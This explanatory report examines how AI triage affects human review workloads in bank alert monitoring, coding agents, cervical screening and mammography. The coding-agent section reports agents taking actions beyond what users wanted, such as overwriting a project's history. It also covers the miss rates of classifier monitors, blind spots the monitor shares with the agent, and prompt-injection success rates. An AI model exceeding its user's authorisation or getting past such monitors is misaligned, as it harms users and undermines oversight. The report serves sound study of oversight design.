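AI triage adds another stage of sorting between the monitoring software and the investigator. An AI system can close alerts that look harmless, or rank alerts so that investigators start with the most suspicious. The argument for triage is that false alarms take up time investigators need for real cases.

Both banks' histories partly support this argument. A consultant told TD in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff were less able to focus on high-risk customers and transactions. US Bank's stated reason for reducing its Security Blanket alerts was also sensible, because its Queries were more likely to detect suspicious activity.

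Better sorting improves detection only if investigators spend the time it saves on further review. Suppose an improved AI ranking concentrates the same 18 errors in 132 cases instead of 264. If the lender's 8 reviewers spend the other half of their time on the next 132 cases, and those contain 6 more errors, they will catch about 19 errors a day instead of 14. If the lender halves the team instead, it will still catch 14, and the only benefit will be lower payroll.

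The objections to the two banks' conduct would apply equally to AI triage. Prosecutors criticised US Bank for basing the number of alerts on staffing instead of risk. FinCEN criticised TD because, for some years, it adjusted its scenarios mainly to reduce false alarms. A 2017 review of TD's software had recommended that the bank also pay attention to catching real cases. A bank that judges an AI system by how many alerts it removes would repeat TD's mistake, since a system that closed every alert would get the best score.

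Someone independent should also check the system. At US Bank, the manager of the monitoring software wrote its validation himself and asked a colleague to acknowledge it, telling the colleague that he wasn't "validating anything". An outside review would have cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

Alerts that an AI system closes are easier to check than activity that never raised an alert, because the bank has a list of them. The bank can sample them every month in the same way as activity below a threshold, but the staffing plan has to include this work. For the lender, a monthly sample of 200 cases takes about six reviewer-days. A manager with a backlog could easily mistake that time for spare capacity.

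## AI coding agents: permission prompts and code review

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and tests software largely by itself, changing files and running commands on a developer's computer. At the two banks, managers kept alerts away from investigators, so too few cases reached a person. Coding agents create the opposite problem, because an agent can ask a developer for approval a hundred times in a day and then deliver more code than the developer's colleagues can read.

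People check an agent's work at two points. While the agent runs, it stops before certain actions, such as deleting a file, and displays a permission prompt so the user can approve or refuse the action. When the code is finished, the developer submits it as a pull request, a proposal to change the team's shared code, and a colleague reviews it before the team merges it. Permission prompts guard against immediate damage, such as the loss of a database, while code review guards against faults in the product. A team that finds a fault after merging can usually revert the change.

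The person answering a permission prompt is also waiting for the agent to finish, so every refusal delays their own work. The lender's reviewers don't have this conflict, since they gain nothing when a particular loan goes through.

### How users answer permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask permission by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The company reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so they don't establish a trend.

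A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Anthropic says that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If a developer gets 100 prompts a day and needs 30 seconds to understand each one, careful review takes 50 minutes a day and repeatedly interrupts other work.

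### What a high approval rate can show

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If the lender's reviewers caught every error and made none of their own, they would still approve 572 of the 600 decisions, or 95%. If they caught only 40% of the errors, they would approve 98%. Most of a coding agent's commands are routine, so even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them.

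The approval rate also depends on which actions trigger a prompt. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and refuses 3. If a new setting lets 84 harmless actions go ahead without asking, the developer sees 16 prompts and still refuses 3. The approval rate drops from 97% to 81%, although the developer is as careful as before.

Users are much more critical when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. This suggests that they pay attention when the question seems worth answering. But a user may reject a plan because they changed their mind about what they want, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught an error.

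Anthropic also ran an experiment that works like a seeded test case. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

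This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake, so developers at work may do better. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between the people or tasks in long and short sessions. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the results, which it published when it announced that an automatic check would replace most prompts.

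### From approving steps to interrupting

Experienced users tend to let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In an Anthropic study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for longer were more likely to let it work without manual approval. Anthropic cautions that part of this shift may just be users changing a default that required approval for every action. Longer-term users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interruptions were more common during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

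*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes three ways of overseeing an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. Interrupting is a form of steering, and it can be a better use of attention than approving a hundred commands one by one. But a higher interruption rate doesn't prove that users catch more mistakes. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad action at the prompt, so people who give up prompts have to interrupt more often to keep the same control.

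Interrupting also works only if the user is watching, and few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong. In the same study, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

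Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but this total combines giving instructions, waiting and reading the results, so it doesn't show how long people spend checking the agent's work. Anthropic's own engineers say that their work has shifted towards managing AI systems.

According to The State of AI, a website that summarises a 2026 Anthropic report, the amount of code that a typical Anthropic engineer merges each day grew eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with AI as without it. If a team's code quadrupled and each line took as long to read as before, an hour of daily code review would become four hours.

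### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

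The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of code reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. If the lender's workload and staff grew at the same rates, 12 reviewers would face 1,860 decisions a day, and the time for each decision would fall from 3.5 minutes to 1.7.

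Human reviewers looked at 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% by the end. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table uses the study's percentages to show what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had before the change.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and left a written comment | 39 | 65 |
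| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with a written comment increased about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three such reviews a month throughout. Almost all the extra code was therefore approved without comment or went through with no human review. The number of pull requests that no colleague had looked at rose about ninefold. Reviewers may read code carefully and approve it without commenting, so the table doesn't show exactly how much scrutiny declined.

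### Review delays, merges and reverts

After the target was announced, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. This is elapsed time, including waiting, so it doesn't measure reviewers' handle time. The pull requests labelled as AI-written also received about 9% more human comments.

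Across the company, the time taken by the slowest tenth of pull requests, from the first saved change to the end of the process, rose to at least 66 hours in 2025 and then fell in early 2026. It fell because the company let more code bypass human review. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. A manager who looked only at the overall figure could easily have concluded that reviewers had caught up.

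There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix rather than a new feature after an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests.

These measures could miss a lot of damage, as the researchers acknowledge. They don't count unfixed defects, failures in production, or code that will be hard to maintain. A steady merge rate is also weak evidence of quality when the company has made approval easier. The revert rate is somewhat better evidence, but a team reverts a change only after someone notices the problem, and weaker review may delay that.

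Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, which makes it harder to tell how much of the extra output AI caused. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company each month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect of adoption. The researchers regard the gain as an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for the tools. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their value.

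The uncertainty about the cause matters less for staffing, because each reviewer had twice as many pull requests whether AI, longer hours or the target itself caused the increase. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a plan based on the number of pull requests would have underestimated the work.

### Code review in open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The review rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. Among the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell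 below 30%. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

Open-source projects have less control over their workload than companies do, because outsiders can submit code. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported more pull requests and complained about low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers. An outsider can now produce a plausible change in minutes, but a volunteer still has to check whether it is correct.

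### The argument about approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. A user has to pursue their own goal, follow a plan with many steps and judge each action the agent proposes. Most proposals are fine, so users get into the habit of approving them quickly. People find it hard to switch from habit to careful analysis in the middle of a task.

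Developers who write less code get less practice at understanding it, and they know less about the particular code they are supposed to check. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If an AI developer trains its system on user approvals as a sign of success, approvals by tired users may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans. These would make it even easier for users to approve without thinking.

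The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about fatigue within a session, but it doesn't show that users lose skill over months. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of work and on developers' own accounts, and they describe the feedback loop as potential.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The experienced Claude Code users who replaced routine approvals with interruptions may be an example. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents act, whereas search engines return results for someone to evaluate, and that agents' abilities are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but note that users rarely read explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong.

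Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) are also concerned about repeated approvals, a problem they call "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security argues that relying on a person to approve an agent's actions fails because people stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He could still be right even though Amazon sells AI agents, which customers may find more useful with fewer interruptions.

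### Limits on what an agent can touch

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent can work freely without reaching everything on the computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which the agent can change files only in its project folder and connect only to approved servers. If it tries to exceed these limits, the user gets a prompt. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with free access to the network could leak confidential files.

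In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%. For the developer with 100 prompts a day, that would leave 16 and cut careful review from 50 minutes to 8. If one of the original 100 was dangerous and still triggered a prompt, the share of prompts that were dangerous would rise from 1% to about 6%. That may help users catch it, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. But the 84% figure measures only interruptions, not whether users catch more of the remaining dangerous actions.

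A sandboxed agent with network access can still leak anything it can read, and one with access to a project can still damage the project's code. Anthropic therefore warns that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk.

### Automatic approval of reversible actions

Teams can also save reviewers' attention by letting the agent act without approval when its actions are easy to undo. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises customers to sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility into those it can take alone, those it must notify a person about and those that need approval first. AWS warns that applying the same oversight to everything holds up routine work or lets dangerous actions through.

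In the auto mode that Anthropic introduced in March 2026, Claude Code can read and search files without asking. It can also change files inside the project, because developers keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes later. An AI classifier checks most other actions, including commands and connections to outside services. Since August, auto mode has been the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

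Reversibility is a sensible criterion, but a mistake can be reversed only if someone notices it. Developers who let an agent change files freely rely on a later test or code review to catch its mistakes. At the company He and colleagues studied, a third of pull requests no longer had a human reviewer.

### AI reviewers

Companies now use AI reviewers for both permission prompts and code review. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a separate agent gives the final approval (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*). Other AI systems comment on pull requests or approve them.

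Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower model rechecks whatever the filter flagged. Together they block only 0.4% of harmless actions, but they also let through more dangerous actions than the filter does alone. In a test on actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. The table shows the full system's results in three tests that Anthropic published.

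| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions from real sessions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 1,053 | 11% |

The first test is the most realistic but the smallest. It had about 9 misses out of 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

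The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the commands, so the classifier did far better than people who had stopped paying attention. A careful user might do better than the classifier, and Anthropic concedes that someone who had checked every action closely would arguably lose some protection by switching to auto mode.

Evidence from normal use is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used manual approval for riskier tasks.

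AI agents can also fall for prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to hijack them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, these attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. None of the 720 attacks on three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the extra checks, so this result is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

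AI reviewers save less effort on code review than one might expect. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code and on a wider survey. Developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. Overloaded teams may be the first to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit. He and colleagues note that research on the quality of automated reviewers has just begun.

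### When the reviewer shares the agent's mistakes

An AI reviewer adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. This is a particular concern when one company's models do both jobs, as in Claude Code, because similar training may lead them to miss similar problems.

Suppose the lender replaced its 8 reviewers with a second AI system that caught 80% of seeded errors. The lender would expect the system to catch 22.4 of the 28 wrong decisions a day. But if 14 of the 28 came from a type of bank statement that both systems misread, the second system would catch none of those and 80% of the other 14, for a total of 11.2, the same number the hurried reviewers catch now. The lender would discover the problem through seeded cases only if some of them used that type of statement.

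Anthropic tries to make its classifier independent by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, they can't lead it to classify a bad action as safe. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on the real cases. Withholding this information doesn't remove blind spots that come from training.

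In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The agent read too much into the request and the classifier repeated the mistake, which gives some reason for concern. A person might also have misread some of these requests, so the cases don't prove that similar training was the cause.

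People and AI can share mistakes too. In the experiment with testers, the classifier missed 116 commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of these if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they refused only 6. Having both check every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. A tired person clicking "approve" is a poor backup for an AI reviewer, although a rested person with more information might do well.

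### What people still review

Anthropic still recommends that people check an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, set targets for how many receive it and how thorough it is, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

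*Level Up!* quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Some developers online criticise the quality of code produced this way or insist that a person should approve every merge, while others would keep human review for selected concerns.

A short list of actions that need human approval can fail in the same way as the banks' alert rules if managers choose its length to fit the available staff. To guard against this, a company can have people check a random sample of the actions and pull requests that went through automatically. AWS also recommends a time limit and a fallback for each approval, so that an agent doesn't wait indefinitely for an absent reviewer. The fallback for a dangerous action should be to refuse it.

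Removing prompts can also add to the work of code review. Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it produced about 25% more pull requests. If a team's output grew by that much, its reviewers would need 25% more hours to review as carefully as before, or would have 20% less time for each pull request.

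## Cancer screening: legal workload limits and tested reductions in reading

US federal rules cap the number of cervical screening slides one person may examine in a day, so laboratories have less freedom to increase workloads than the software company that let each code reviewer's load double along with its pull requests. The cap was set before software took over part of the work, so regulators later had to decide how much a software-assisted slide should count toward it. They allowed a faster pace than the evidence supported. Breast screening in Sweden is a better model for reducing human work, because researchers there tested the reduction on more than 100,000 women.

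### The scandal behind the limit

In a Pap test, a clinician takes cells from the cervix and sends them to a laboratory. There, a cytotechnologist, or screener, examines them on a slide under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. Most slides are normal, and a screener who sees nothing wrong can report the result as negative, usually without a second person checking the slide.

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal described "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests* reported that screeners in some laboratories read four times as many specimens as experts recommended. It also cited studies suggesting that screeners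 missed one in four cases of cervical cancer, though the figure doesn't separate hurried laboratories from careful ones.

Walt Bogdanich won a 1988 Pulitzer Prize for writing the Wall Street Journal's reports. The *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* became law on 31 October that year.

### The 100-slide rule

Under the regulation that implements the law, 42 CFR 493.1274, a screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which works out to 4.8 minutes per slide. A screener who works only four hours may examine 50. The pace limit applies even in a laboratory with very few slides, so a screener who spent four minutes on a single slide would technically break the rule.

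The maximum is 100 slides a day, but the laboratory's technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener based on performance. The supervisor must reassess that limit at least every six months, according to Roberson's (2012) summary of the rule. Someone who makes too many mistakes at 100 slides a day might get a limit of 80. In practice, personal limits seem to have little effect. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, estimated in Paxton's article that 95% to 99% of screeners had the maximum limit.

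One reason may be that laboratories have weak evidence on which to base a lower limit. They routinely re-examine 10% of the slides a screener has called negative. By one published estimate, a second look finds only about 30% of the abnormalities that the first one missed, so routine checks would find about 3 in every 100 missed abnormalities. CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* describes a proposal to use seeded test cases by putting slides with known abnormalities into the normal workload.

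States can set stricter limits. California's limit is 80 slides a day. New York allows 80 cervical slides, or up to 96 if the laboratory director approves it for a screener with a good record. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 100 and removing the exception.

Inspectors need only the number of slides and the hours worked to enforce a slide limit. California's and Arizona's rules for insurance doctors are much harder to enforce because they set no minimum review time. If a screener exceeds the slide limit, the laboratory must rescreen all the slides from that day. Bredt said he had never known a laboratory to notice a violation before he calculated the hourly pace himself, because the laboratories' forms tracked only daily totals.

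The number came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation by Gutierrez (2016), an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ann Moriarty, a pathologist, told Paxton that the number had no scientific backing. She would first decide what share of abnormalities screeners should detect, then set the limit at the workload that allows it. If the goal was 95% and screeners reached it only at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40.

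### Counting slides read with software

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and selects the 22 small areas, or fields of view, where the cells look most suspicious, based on features such as the size of the nuclei and how darkly they stain. If the screener finds nothing abnormal in those fields, they can report the slide as negative. Otherwise they have to examine the whole slide. FocalPoint, a competing system that selects 10 fields, followed in 2008. Both systems apply a routing rule within each slide, and on most slides the screener only has to look at the selected fields.

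The FDA at first allowed 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint. Laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count slides that a screener had examined both in the machine-selected fields and in full, so in July 2010 the FDA published a counting rule with an overall limit of 100 slides a day. Gutierrez gives the times on which the rule is based.

| What the screener examines | Counts as | Time allowed |
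|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

Suppose a screener examines only the selected fields on 60 slides, and both the fields and the whole slide on another 20:

60 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 30 + 30 = 60 slide equivalents

The screener has handled 80 slides but used 60% of the daily limit, or 288 of the 480 minutes in an eight-hour day. The 20 slides that needed a full review took as much time as the other 60 together.

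The weights are consistent with one another, since 2.4 and 4.8 minutes add up to 7.2. It is less clear whether they match the time the work requires. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention timed 102 screeners, the median for slides examined only in full was close to 4.8 minutes. But Gutierrez notes that the limit might have to change if the FDA used the 75th percentile, a time that a quarter of the slides exceed. As with the Indiana judges, timing people at work also doesn't show how long they should take.

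The weight of 0.5 is the hardest to defend, because some of the work takes just as long when the screener looks at fewer cells. The chair of an American Society of Cytopathology task force presented its calculation of this effect in Elsheikh (2012), *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*. At 200 slides a day, a screener has 144 seconds for each. Handling and aligning the slide takes 48 seconds and computer work takes 43, which leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, the screener would have 197 seconds for the same fields. Halving the total time per slide cuts the time for examining the fields by almost three-quarters. The lender's reviewers would lose a similar share of their checking time if they needed two minutes to open a file, since a cut from 8 minutes to 3.5 would leave 1.5 minutes for checking instead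 of 6.

The original limits of 200 and 170 also came from trials in which hardly anyone screened for a full day. In the ThinPrep trial, the fastest screener averaged about 121 slides in 4.2 hours a day, which the manufacturer converted to 230 by assuming the same pace for eight hours. The laboratory whose screeners worked nearly full days averaged 109 slides a day. In the FocalPoint trial, none of the screeners with reported results averaged more than five hours a day. The trials also left out the time needed to check patients' histories and enter results.

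### Accuracy at higher speeds

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System*, tested what happened when screeners sped up. Three screeners in Indianapolis examined 9,667 slides over eight weeks. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. In the last two weeks, their supervisors asked them to try to go about 15% faster still, but set no quota. Levi and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other screeners and the FocalPoint imaging system, and Elsheikh's presentation gives their results.

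| | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fastest pace | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, fastest pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 88 | 118 | 77 | 114 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides with a full review | 25% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides found abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |

For the fastest ThinPrep phase, the screeners' individual results add up to 8.6% abnormal slides, not the published 8.3%. Even with the higher figure, the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the decline was in borderline findings. Among the borderline slides that screeners reported, the share that tested positive for human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%, which suggests that they had started to pass over less obvious changes.

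Colleagues rescreened every slide in the ThinPrep study and found that the share of abnormal slides the three screeners had missed rose from 3.8% in the first phase to 7.0% in the last. These percentages are based on only 11 and 21 misses, so the increase could be due to chance. Elsheikh et al. argue that it becomes statistically significant if they triple the counts to allow for errors that the rescreening also missed. This is unconvincing because tripling the counts adds no new observations.

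In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had saved time by ignoring subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide, and by no longer looking outside the selected fields or showing difficult cases to colleagues. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and said they couldn't keep up the pace routinely.

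The sample was small, with six screeners over six to eight weeks. They might have adapted with more time or feedback, and the three in Indianapolis knew that colleagues would check their slides. Still, the two experiments agree with a review of earlier studies by Renshaw and colleagues, which Elsheikh summarises. At 60 to 103 slides a day, the software consistently helped screeners find more serious abnormalities. Above 103 it didn't, so laboratories could use it to improve accuracy or to save a lot of time, but apparently not both.

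These studies count every slide as one. The fastest pace in the ThinPrep experiment was about 83 slide equivalents a day under the FDA's counting rule. The screeners averaged 6.7 hours of screening a day, for which the prorated limit is 84. They therefore found fewer abnormalities even though their average pace was just within the legal limit.

The task force recommended lower limits in September 2011, and several professional societies endorsed them. A screener should spend at most seven hours of an eight-hour shift on Pap tests and take breaks away from the microscope. A laboratory's average should not exceed 70 slide equivalents a day. Screeners should also examine at least 15% of slides in full, or twice the percentage found to be abnormal, whichever is higher. In an example from Elsheikh (2015), 100 slides, 20 of which get a full review, count as exactly 70 slide equivalents. The federal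 limit would allow 143 slides with the same mix. Because the limit of 70 applies to the laboratory's average, a fast and accurate screener may exceed it.

The minimum for full reviews discourages screeners from saving time by skipping them. A slide counts three times as much toward the limit if the screener decides to examine all of it, and a screener who never did so could finish 200 slides a day. Bredt told Paxton that some people in the field object to counting such a slide as 1.5, because this penalises screeners for finding abnormalities and because screeners already have an impression of the slide when they start the full review.

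### How a maximum becomes a target

The federal rule forbids laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target, and the FDA repeated the warning in 2010. But a published maximum gives managers a number to plan with, and anyone who examines fewer slides can look slow. Moriarty told Paxton that after the FDA approved the first imaging system, there were rumours that owners would tell screeners to finish 200 slides before going home, but she didn't know of any laboratory that did this.

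According to Elsheikh, some laboratories gave screeners individual "expectations" instead of quotas. These expectations are usually considered legal because they don't require a minimum number of slides. The supervisors in the Indianapolis experiment did the same, but the screeners treated the expectation as a quota, and two of them used timers to keep pace.

A survey of 31 laboratories, also in Elsheikh's presentation, found that about 42% of non-hospital laboratories, but no hospital laboratories, averaged more than 100 slides a day per screener, counting each slide as one. Few large commercial laboratories took part, so the survey provides little evidence about them.

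Suppose a law limited the lender's reviewers to 41 files a day, the most they could check in 5.5 hours at 8 minutes each. A manager who planned for 41 would need only 15 reviewers for 600 decisions. That plan would be legal, but it is the same full schedule that can't absorb a rush of applications. A legal maximum should be well above the number in the staffing plan.

Gutierrez proposed replacing the FDA's fixed weights with personal ones. The imaging system would start with the median times and adjust them to each screener's work over the previous two to four weeks. This would be fairer to people who are slow or fast for good reasons. But, like targets based on last quarter's handle times, personal weights could push screeners to work ever faster unless the laboratory also measured their accuracy. Gutierrez suggested keeping each weight within a range from the timing study. This would limit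 the effect.

Newer software is likely to revive the argument. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy compared with the ThinPrep Imaging System*, screeners took 70 seconds to review a slide with the newer system and 138 seconds with ThinPrep, and they agreed with the final diagnosis about equally often with both. At 70 seconds a slide, an eight-hour day would allow 411 slides. A limit based on that figure would repeat the mistake of the early trials, because nobody knows how accurate a screener would be on the four-hundredth slide of the day.

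### The MASAI trial of breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Double reading catches some cancers that one person would miss, but it takes a lot of time from specialists who are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed the second reading.

Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups and later excluded 19 from the analysis, according to HealthDay (2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, two radiologists then read each high-risk scan and one read each of the others, with suspicious areas marked by the AI.

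The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Earlier results showed that radiologists in that group also found 29% more cancers (Kohli, 2026, *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*). Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women, so 44% fewer is 112. If every scan was read either once or twice, about 12 in 100 were read twice.

The 44% reduction in readings would save 44% of reading time only if each reading took as long as before. If radiologists spent 20% longer on each one because they also had to examine the AI's marks, the saving in time would be 33%. A hospital that wants to plan its staffing from the trial would also have to measure how long each reading takes.

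### Cancers found between screenings

To test whether the new method was safe, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last scheduled one. Radiologists could have found more cancers at screening and still missed some dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer isn't always a reader's mistake, because a fast-growing cancer may not have been visible at the screening. But cancers like that should be about equally common in both groups, since participants were randomly assigned.

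There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 cases. Kohli's article reports this as a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the years after screening. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. By a rough calculation from the counts, the true rate with AI could be between 35% lower and 19% higher. The results support the conclusion that AI-supported reading was "non-inferior", meaning that the researchers could rule out its being worse than double reading by more than a margin they had set in advance.

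Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 73.8% in the control group and significantly higher in the AI group. The implied number of cancers found in the control group is about 262. With 29% more, screening would have found about 338 in the AI group, a sensitivity of about 80%.

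On these estimates, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 might have appeared later or at the next screening, when treatment could have been harder. Some might never have harmed the woman, and treating those would do more harm than good. ecancer, which carries the Lancet's press release, reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer over the next two years. This suggests a real benefit, but it doesn't show how many of the additional diagnoses were unnecessary.

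### Why fewer readings differ from faster ones

In Sweden, the MASAI trial saved 44% of reading time by removing the second reading from scans where it was least likely to find anything. Radiologists didn't have to read any faster. Keeping two radiologists and giving each 44% less time per scan would have saved as much time, but every woman's mammogram would then have had two hurried readings. In Sokolovskaya and colleagues' small CT experiment, radiologists missed more when they hurried.

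If the AI system had given many cancers a low risk score, the extra readings would have gone to the wrong women. The researchers could check for such errors using cancers that appeared later, whereas US Bank stopped the tests that showed what its alert limits missed.

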